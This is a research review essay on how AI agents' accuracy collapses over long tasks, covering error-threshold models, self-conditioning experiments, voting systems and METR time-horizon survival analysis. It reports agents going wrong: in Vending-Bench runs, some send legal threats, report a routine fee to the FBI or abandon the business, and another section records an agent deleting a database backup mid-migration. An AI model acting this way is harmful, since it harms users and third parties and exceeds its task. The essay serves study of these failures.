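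In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) set out to test whether errors accumulate gradually or performance drops sharply. In their main experiment, an agent had at most 40 steps to move objects between rooms and containers. They varied how many rooms, containers and items it had to track. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, always succeeded with 5 to track and never with 20 or more. Finer tests put its transition at about 14, compared with 10 for Llama 3 70B, 16 for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini.

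Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors should produce a fairly gradual decline, but they found drops of more than 30 points between neighbouring settings. This rules out a constant error rate, but the errors could still be independent and become more frequent when there is more to track. Over 40 steps, an error rate of 0.2% per step gives 92% success and a rate of 5% gives 13%, so a rise of less than 5 percentage points in the error rate per step is enough to produce a sharp drop.

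It is also hard to say how common such cliffs are. Song and Cai chose this puzzle for their main experiment because two models had already dropped at least 20 points on it in pilot runs, although they found similar transitions in two other simulated environments.

The agent kept a written record of where everything was, and Song and Cai compared it with the truth at every step. In more than 70% of the failed runs near the transition, the record had gone badly wrong before the agent made its first illegal move, so errors had been building up while every action was still legal. The median lead was two steps.

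### Errors that add up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain steep drops by a build-up of this kind, but inside the model's computation. They consider tasks such as adding long numbers or reversing a list, where a simple rule solves the problem if the model applies it often enough. The length of the task, *c*, is the number of digits, list items or moves. Their derivation runs as follows:

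1. To produce the next token, a language model gives a weight to every earlier token, a mechanism known as attention. In long addition, the next digit depends on one digit from each number and a carry, so all other digits should have no weight. In a real model they have a little.
2. These small errors add up along the text. If they were unrelated, many would cancel and the total would grow with the square root of *c*. Raju and Netrapalli assume that they line up, because the text contains the same few digits over and over, so the total grows in proportion to *c*. They write this growth as *c* to the power α, where α is ½ for unrelated errors and 1 for aligned ones.
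3. The model's calculation ends in a vector (a list of numbers), and the model prints the token whose own vector is closest. A small error leaves the closest token unchanged. A wrong token appears only when the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold, τ.
4. The whole output is correct if even the largest error in the run stays below τ. This avoids multiplying probabilities step by step, which would be wrong here because the same faulty weights affect every step.
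5. The largest error differs from one input to the next. Raju and Netrapalli split it into *q* parts, one for each direction in which a plausible wrong token lies. They assume that each part follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ*c*.

Accuracy, *a*, is then the probability that the squares of *q* bell-curve numbers add up to less than τ². With *r* = *q*σ²/τ² as a measure of noise, standard statistics gives

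*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version, in which the integral stops at the second argument. Only *r* and *q* have to come from data. For *q* = 2, the formula reduces to *a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). The table uses *r* = 0.0001 and compares the result with constant, independent errors that give the same accuracy at a length of 100.

| Length *c* | Threshold formula | Constant, independent errors |
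|---|---|---|
| 25 | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

Accuracy under the threshold formula stays almost perfect at first, then drops by 35 points over one doubling of length and 41 over the next. Independent errors could never produce drops that steep. Yet nothing in the model changes at a length of 100, and each extra token adds the same amount of noise. Similarly, a digital television picture stays flawless as the signal weakens, and then breaks up.

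Larger values of *q* make the fall even steeper. With *q* = 14, accuracy can drop from 99% to 1% as the task grows to two and a half times its original length, enough to reproduce the drop between 12 and 30 products.

At very long lengths, the accuracy predicted by the threshold formula falls more slowly than that predicted by the other formula. It shrinks in proportion to *c* to the power −α*q*, so with *q* = 2 and α = 1, each doubling of *c* divides it by about four. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2α*q*, which would mean dividing by sixteen, but this seems to be a mistake. The appendix gives −α*q*, which follows from the formula.

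### How well the threshold formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including list reversal, binary addition, multiplication and chains of small calculations. They used about 200,000 different prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which wrote out their reasoning. The formula closely matched the measured accuracy in nearly all cases.

Raju and Netrapalli's version of Tower of Hanoi always had 10 disks, with shuffled labels so that memorised solutions would not help. The prompt gave a rule for finding each move, and the models had to list the first *c* moves. The fitted values imply that accuracy falls below 50% at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. Since the models were given the method, Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the drop comes from accumulated random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

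The good fit shows that steadily growing noise is enough to produce such drops. It is weaker evidence that attention is the source, because the researchers measured only final answers, not attention weights, and a formula with two adjustable parameters can match many S-shaped curves. The data also don't show whether the errors line up, since α = ½ and α = 1 fit equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer 1 because it gives values of *q* that are easier to interpret. They state that the compounding formula fits poorly but give no figures for the comparison.

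The formula failed completely on plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for different lengths, so no single noise level applied. To check, they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and made the model split the numbers into digits, pair them up and carry step by step. Pro's accuracy then followed the curve. This supports their explanation, though the fitted *q* was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret because *q* is meant to count directions.

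They also used the theory to reduce errors. If a model goes wrong because it mixes up similar digits, labeling the digits should help. For multiplication, they told Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that the hundreds digit became the coefficient of *x*². The noise parameter *r* fell from 0.022 to 0.0038. According to the fitted curves, the length at which Flash's accuracy was 50% rose from about 8 digits to about 17, compared with about 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt.

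This is probably the paper's most useful result, because it turns a theory of failure into a way to prevent it. But it doesn't quite isolate the effect of the labels, because the new prompt also made Flash write every coefficient on a separate line and told it to check its conversions carefully. Either of these changes could have helped.

Researchers could also test the two accounts of steady error more directly by giving a model the same sums repeatedly. If errors are independent accidents, a model that fails on a sum may well get it right on the next try. In the threshold model, the input determines the size of the error, so the same sums should fail every time. Raju and Netrapalli used different prompts throughout, so their data can't be used for this test.

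### Does reasoning have a critical length?

Other theorists go further and propose that every model has a maximum length of reasoning, beyond which it becomes unreliable. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, starts from a model's "decision advantage", the probability that it is heading for the right conclusion minus the probability that it is heading for the wrong one. Liao assumes that every step shrinks this advantage by at least a fixed proportion. After *L* steps it is then at most ρ₀e^(−γ*L*), where ρ₀ is the initial advantage and γ the rate of decay. It drops below a chosen level τ by the critical length

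*L*\* = (1/γ) ln(ρ₀/τ)

The curve is the same smooth exponential as *pⁿ*, with no abrupt change at the critical length. That length is where the curve crosses τ, a threshold the analyst chooses. If each step removes 1% of an advantage that starts at 1, the critical length is 69 steps for τ = 0.5 and 229 steps for τ = 0.1.

The formula's assumption of steady loss is also questionable. Liao acknowledges that it is an idealisation and isn't derived from how language models work. A model normally has the original question in its context throughout, so longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make it lose track of its goal.

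Liao's experiments hardly test the theory. One uses simulated agents that guess at random. Another, on a chain of steps with no choices to make, would be the most relevant, but the paper describes only the set-up and gives no results. In the third, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o played a text adventure, and they explored more rooms and backtracked less when a program periodically reset them and removed repeated moves. However, the program stored each model's answers and reused them whenever the same room and options came up, so an agent without resets could get stuck in a loop on a short run as easily as on a long one. Liao did not measure *L*\* for any model.

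Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, assume that each step amplifies the errors already present and adds some new noise. Reasoning fails when the total exceeds a tolerance Ψ, which happens at

*N*\* = (1/2λ) ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

Here λ is the rate of amplification and σ² is the variance of the noise added at each step. This theory is much more pessimistic than the other two. In Raju and Netrapalli's threshold model, halving the size of the errors doubles the length a model can manage. If errors amplify, halving them only adds a fixed number of steps. With λ = 0.1 and a tolerance 50 times the noise variance, the limit is about 12 steps. Halving the errors raises it to 19, and halving them again raises it to 26. Researchers could test this by comparing models with different error rates, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

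The researchers tested real models on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Success fell below 10% beyond about 20 steps, and they put the limit at about 12 steps for Mistral-7B and 22 for the larger Mixtral. These figures show that long solutions often fail, but they don't independently confirm the formula. The researchers estimated λ from how widely a model spreads its attention, then calibrated that estimate on 100 problems in which people had marked where the reasoning collapsed. This calibration built in some agreement between the estimate and the failures.

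The reported scores are also inconsistent. With ordinary written reasoning, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scores 12.5% on Omni-MATH in one table and 76.8% in another. The paper calls the model Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in the other, but a different version is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

If all language models had a short critical length, they should fail on any long chain, even a simple one. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models on chains of up to 128 rules, such as "if A then B, if B then C", and asked whether the last statement was true. Most models' accuracy stayed close to 100% at every length. To reach even 95% accuracy on 128 links, a model that actually worked through them would need to get 99.96% of the steps right.

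The correct answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model could get full marks without following the chain. The models without reasoning training also had room for only a short answer, so they probably didn't write out 128 steps. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain, these models scored almost zero. That result is also ambiguous, because the models had no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if premises conflicted. A better test would break some chains at a random link and require the models to notice.

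## Do early mistakes cause more mistakes later in a run?

A language model's earlier output, including any mistakes, is part of the input for each new step, so an early mistake may affect the odds of later ones. The simplest account of steady errors leaves this out. It assumes that steps are independent, so a mistake at step 7 doesn't change the odds of a mistake at step 8.

An early mistake can lead to wrong results later in a run in two ways. It can make the model more likely to make new mistakes, an effect known as self-conditioning. Or the model can do every later step correctly but build on the original mistake, like a bookkeeper who miscopies one figure and then adds up the column without error.

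Ordinary runs are poor evidence for either effect, because mistakes also cluster when the task is hard. A run on a very hard bug will contain many mistakes even if none of them causes another. To find out whether one mistake leads to the next, researchers have to insert mistakes deliberately and see what follows.

### Planting errors in a model's history

Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in their running-sum task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result. The prompt supplies both the facts and the plan, so any mistake the model makes is in carrying out the plan.

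In the main tests, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

This decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, the smaller models still did worse than at turn 1, so length must have caused that drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased.

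Larger models largely overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when the prompt contains correct examples to imitate.

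The experiment is good evidence that early mistakes cause later ones. It is weaker evidence of how much this matters in practice, because a model that rarely makes mistakes has few of its own to read.

### Why thinking helps

However, when Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, earlier mistakes did not affect accuracy at turn 100, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

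They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. The software also deletes the written reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons afresh each turn. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

The experiments don't show which reason matters more, but written reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent self-conditioning. Ordinary models still self-conditioned when told to reason step by step. The first version of this test was flawed because the planted answers contradicted the reasoning next to them, but the effect remained when the researchers used a program to write matching reasoning.

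Self-conditioning also doesn't explain accuracy cliffs well on tasks that allow no mistakes, because the run has already failed by the time the effect can start. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 20% of steps after that. It completes 37% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, the same as if its error rate had stayed at 1%. So self-conditioning can't explain the timing of the first illegal move in a Tower of Hanoi solution, unless the model had already made mistakes in its written reasoning. The effect matters more on tasks where an agent can keep going after a mistake or fix it.

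Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among reasoning models, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 2,000. These 2025 results cover only single turns, so they don't show how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones.

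The effect of length has probably shrunk since then. The software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on an OpenAI test of finding items in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% on texts up to twice as long. But finding an item is easier than doing a long calculation correctly, and the test contains no planted mistakes.

### Do real agents self-condition?

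Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in more realistic tasks, using failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They searched for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed, and estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

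Sinha and colleagues warn that whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of judgement. Also, because nobody edited these histories, an agent may have repeated a bad search because it could not come up with a better one, not because it had read its earlier attempts. The percentages are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many of these failures involve self-conditioning.

Repetition isn't always a bad sign, because programmers also rerun the same tests as they edit. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, some of which involve reconstructing software, reports that in the first 40 steps of runs at least that long, 28% of GPT-6 Astra's commands and 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated an earlier one.

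Some agents show no sign of getting worse during long runs. *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long web tasks, gave Claude Opus 4.6 up to 200 steps on hard tasks. Its score was 44.5% at 100 steps, 59.5% at 150 and 76.5% at 200, and its efficiency over whole runs was about the same with a 200-step limit as with a 100-step limit. These results don't rule out self-conditioning, because runs that go wrong may be hidden among the many that are still making progress. In one run that went wrong, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates and never wrote the trip plan the user had asked for.

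### Correct work on a wrong foundation

An early error can ruin a run without any further mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives the example of an agent that builds an intermediate database table, forgets to filter out deleted records, and bases all its later analyses on that table. The queries run, but every total is too high. Consistency checks would find nothing wrong because the results agree with each other.

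The paper sorts failures into seven types:

- trouble with the environment, such as a change on a web page that the agent doesn't notice
- misunderstood instructions
- false assumptions
- planning errors
- "catastrophic forgetting", in which the agent ignores a rule that is still in its context
- memory limits, which push earlier information out of the context
- "history error accumulation", in which early mistakes compound

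A single run can have several of these. The missing filter is a case of history error accumulation, but the paper also uses that label when an agent repeatedly clicks the same broken button. The two cases need different remedies because the agent has a chance to notice that the button is broken, but not that the filter is missing.

The paper covers more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks. Planning errors were among the most common failures. They often came early, and some could not be undone. For example, one agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data. A language model assigned most of the labels, and it agreed well with a human expert on a sample of 40 failures. However, labels assigned after the fact can't show that an early mistake caused the later ones.

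Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested whether one mistake leads to more in Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and numbered each line. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. In 20 further runs, Serval raised one line number in the model's own history by 10, at step 100 or later. In all 20, the model continued from the altered number and never corrected it.

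Every step after that is correct by the step accuracy measure that Sinha and colleagues use, because the model added one each time. So a run can have perfect step accuracy from step 101 onward even though all of those lines are wrong.

Errors like this also arise without sabotage. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, while the arithmetic on each record stayed about as accurate. A monitor that checked only the arithmetic would have missed the numbering errors.

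### Vending machines and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models, with five runs each, in a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices. These tasks are simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages, and every model had runs that broke down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, with an average final worth of $2,218, but it made no sales in its worst run, which ended at $476.

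The trouble usually began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery:

1. A supplier confirms an order and gives the expected date of arrival.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes that the goods are there, although they may not arrive until later in the day.
3. It tells an assistant program to fill the machine, and the assistant reports an error because the goods are missing.
4. Instead of waiting a few hours or checking again, the agent looks for a more dramatic explanation.

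In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent declared the business closed after about 18 days. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, the agent reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and kept doing so for about 1,300 messages.

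These runs look like self-conditioning, since each message built on the last. But the simulation doesn't separate that effect from a persistent false belief, which would produce much the same emails.

Backlund and Petersson examined whether the models broke down because their memory was full. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Across the nine models, the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped were almost unrelated (correlation 0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Nine averages are a small sample, but they make it unlikely that growing text alone caused the failures. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Self-conditioning could explain this, because a larger memory holds more of the agent's own mistakes, but so could a general weakness with long texts.

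Andon Labs has since released a harder version, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes as a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers and unreliable deliveries. AI Engineer (2026) published a chart from a conference talk in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished with the most money, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In a version with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 ended with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

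Newer models run the business better, but average balances can't show how often a run still derails or why. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending test with several sites, also notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents fail.

### Recovery with and without an error message

The compounding formula assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake, but even a modest ability to do so can greatly raise its success rate. Without repair, the billing agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes only 5% of 300-step fixes. If it had a 10% chance at each step of noticing that it had gone wrong and getting back on track, it would finish about 91% of those fixes on track. With a 1% chance of repair per step the figure is about 50%, and with a 0.1% chance it is about 12%. (In the long run, the share is *r*/(*r* + *e*), where *e* is the chance of going wrong at each step and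 *r* is the chance of repair.) How often an agent repairs its mistakes can therefore matter as much as how often it makes them, as long as it can still undo them.

Agents seem to be much better at fixing mistakes when they get feedback that they have failed. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 14 agents in a shared survival game for seven hours, where they had to find food, make tools, build shelters and fight. Every agent that ran out of food eventually fed itself, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site. MiMo-V2.6-Pro received 468 rejections along the way and succeeded more by trying again than by understanding the error.

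The agents did worse when no message prompted them. Five of them finished all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions. The guide explained on the same page how to fit a door lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone, but only three of the five fitted one. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on to other things as soon as the counter reached 37 out of 37.

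Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents on track during the long job, and that they lost track of details that had no counter. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. There was only one seven-hour run, and the agents were free to choose their own goals, so they may have left out the lock deliberately.

An error message isn't always enough for an agent to correct its mistake. In the vending runs, agents got an error when they tried to stock goods they didn't have, but the error didn't identify the cause, and they made up a false explanation. One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. It had given up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it worked out from the date of an email that the delivery had come after its attempt to stock the machine, and it started selling again.

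*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that self-correction does not reliably improve models' reasoning unless it is grounded in outside feedback. The running-sum task suggests some reasons why. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total, and recalculate it if necessary, before every new word. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks took up so much context that the models ran out of it sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

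Outside help worked much better in Serval's ledger. When a line before each new record gave the last correct number, all 20 sabotaged runs returned to the right count within two steps. These reminders were always correct because the test software knew the right answer. In real work, an agent can get such reminders only for facts that an ordinary program can track, such as a bank balance or the number of records processed.

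Another remedy is to hide earlier mistakes from the model. Sinha and colleagues found that models stayed accurate for longer when they could see only the most recent turns. This suits a running sum, where the last total contains everything the model needs. It would be a bad idea for an agent whose first message told it never to touch the payments database, because the agent could no longer see that instruction.

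### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests an extreme version of this idea with a system called MAKER. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one wrong move.

MAKER never asks a model for more than one move. Each step works as follows:

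1. A fresh call to the model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It sees nothing else of the history.
2. The model gives the next move and the position that results from it.
3. MAKER throws the answer away if it is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens.
4. Further calls answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
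5. The winning position goes into the next step.

No call gives the model a record of its past mistakes, so self-conditioning can't build up. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as Meyerson and colleagues added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This supports the view that models do worse on larger puzzles because they have to write longer solutions, not because individual moves are harder.

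Voting deals with the errors that remain. Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p*, that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer and that an answer needs a lead of *k* votes to win. The right answer then wins with probability

*P* = *pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)

The chance of a perfect run is *P* multiplied by itself once for every move. For 20 disks, this gives:

| Lead needed | Each vote 90% right | Each vote 99% right | Each vote 99.9% right |
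|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | almost 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | almost 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A slightly larger lead makes a wrong result much less likely because each increase multiplies the odds against one. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of calls grows only a little faster than the length of the task. The total is still large, with a lead of three requiring at least three million calls for 20 disks.

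The calculation depends on errors being independent. In a trial on 10,000 positions, two separate sets of answers had no errors on the same position. But in the full run, a few positions caused far more errors than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of answers. Discarding suspect answers helped reduce these repeated errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, and errors in the longer answers were more likely to coincide.

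On the running sum, Sinha and colleagues found that voting gave Gemma 3 12B only a marginal gain. One likely reason is that all the voters read the same history, including its mistakes, and had to answer without any working. Voting removes random errors but not errors that most voters share. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and otherwise goes to the same wrong answer, and voting stops when one answer leads by three, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time. MAKER doesn't recheck earlier moves, so one wrong move chosen this way would spoil everything after it.

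The method therefore works only if somebody knows the strategy and divides the work into steps in advance. A short description of the current state must contain everything needed for the next step, and the right answer must be the most common one at every step. In MAKER, the votes must also match exactly. Tower of Hanoi meets all these conditions, and as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a short program could solve it too. They have begun to let models divide up the work themselves, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

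The billing bug meets hardly any of the conditions. Nobody knows the steps until the agent finds the cause, and a sensible engineer could open any of several files next, so votes for good moves might never match. If the rounding function looks like the obvious cause, most voters may well choose it, and the vote would confirm the mistake that ruins the run.

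## Does the risk of failure rise or fall as a run goes on?

If early mistakes lead to more mistakes, an agent's risk of failure should rise as it works. But the risk could fall, because an agent that is still on track after an hour has probably understood the task. Most attempts to find out use data on how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, collected by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

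### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a human expert would take. If an engineer would need two hours to fix a billing bug, it counts as a two-hour task, even if the agent finishes in 20 minutes. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the agent can work alone for two hours.

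To estimate horizons, METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and lets each agent try every task several times. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of *h* if β is 1.

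In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the test contained few very long tasks and many of their human times were guesses. None of the roughly 230 tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that the newest models failed relatively few of them. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

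METR added much longer tasks and published new results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Models do less well when a task requires judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

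The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain, which makes it harder to infer risk from it. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower. METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's results, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper.

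### A half-life for agents

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines keep working. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of time given no failure so far. For AI agents, researchers usually measure time by how long the work would take a person, so the second hour of a task is the work a person would do in their second hour.

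Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, as it does with a constant error rate per step. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance.

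If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the data were.

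Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Human success seemed to decline more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord also pointed out that combining results from people of different abilities would produce the same slow decline.

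### The case for a falling risk

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a slightly more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

The scale *s* sets how long an agent lasts, and the shape *k* sets how its hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls over time if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives these estimates as around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans.

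These differences matter most for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. The table shows the success rates the formula gives for three workers with the same 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | *k* = 1 (constant risk) | *k* = 0.6 (agents) | *k* = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

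Ord gave up the constant hazard because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, and concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. The better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve. But the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, at a twentieth of the length that the logistic curve does. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

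### Mixing easy and hard tasks

But curves like these mix different tasks, as Ruiqi Zhao points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Even tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can make a constant risk appear to fall.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, whatever their length. The agent has a constant 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a constant 50% chance in each hour of a hard one.

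| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent risk in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The last column compares each success rate with the one above it. For example, success drops from 70% to 53% between one and two hours, so 24% of the successes are lost. The apparent risk falls by almost half over four hours, although no task becomes safer. This happens because hard tasks drop out of the successes quickly, leaving nearly all successes on longer tasks to easy ones.

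METR's tasks do vary in this way. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR says that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

Zhao shows that, in a standard model of such mixtures, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 means only that the true shape within tasks is at least 0.6, so the risk could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than the values that had convinced Ord. The logistic curve has the same problem when β is 1 or less, which means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

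Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. It weakens the case for a falling hazard without restoring the case for a constant one, because a mixture could also hide a rising hazard.

Another reason not to read the curve as describing a single run comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Human time is probably a poor measure of difficulty in that range. That explanation is more natural than the literal survival-curve reading, in which agents almost never fail between the second and the thirtieth minute of a task.

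### What repeated runs add

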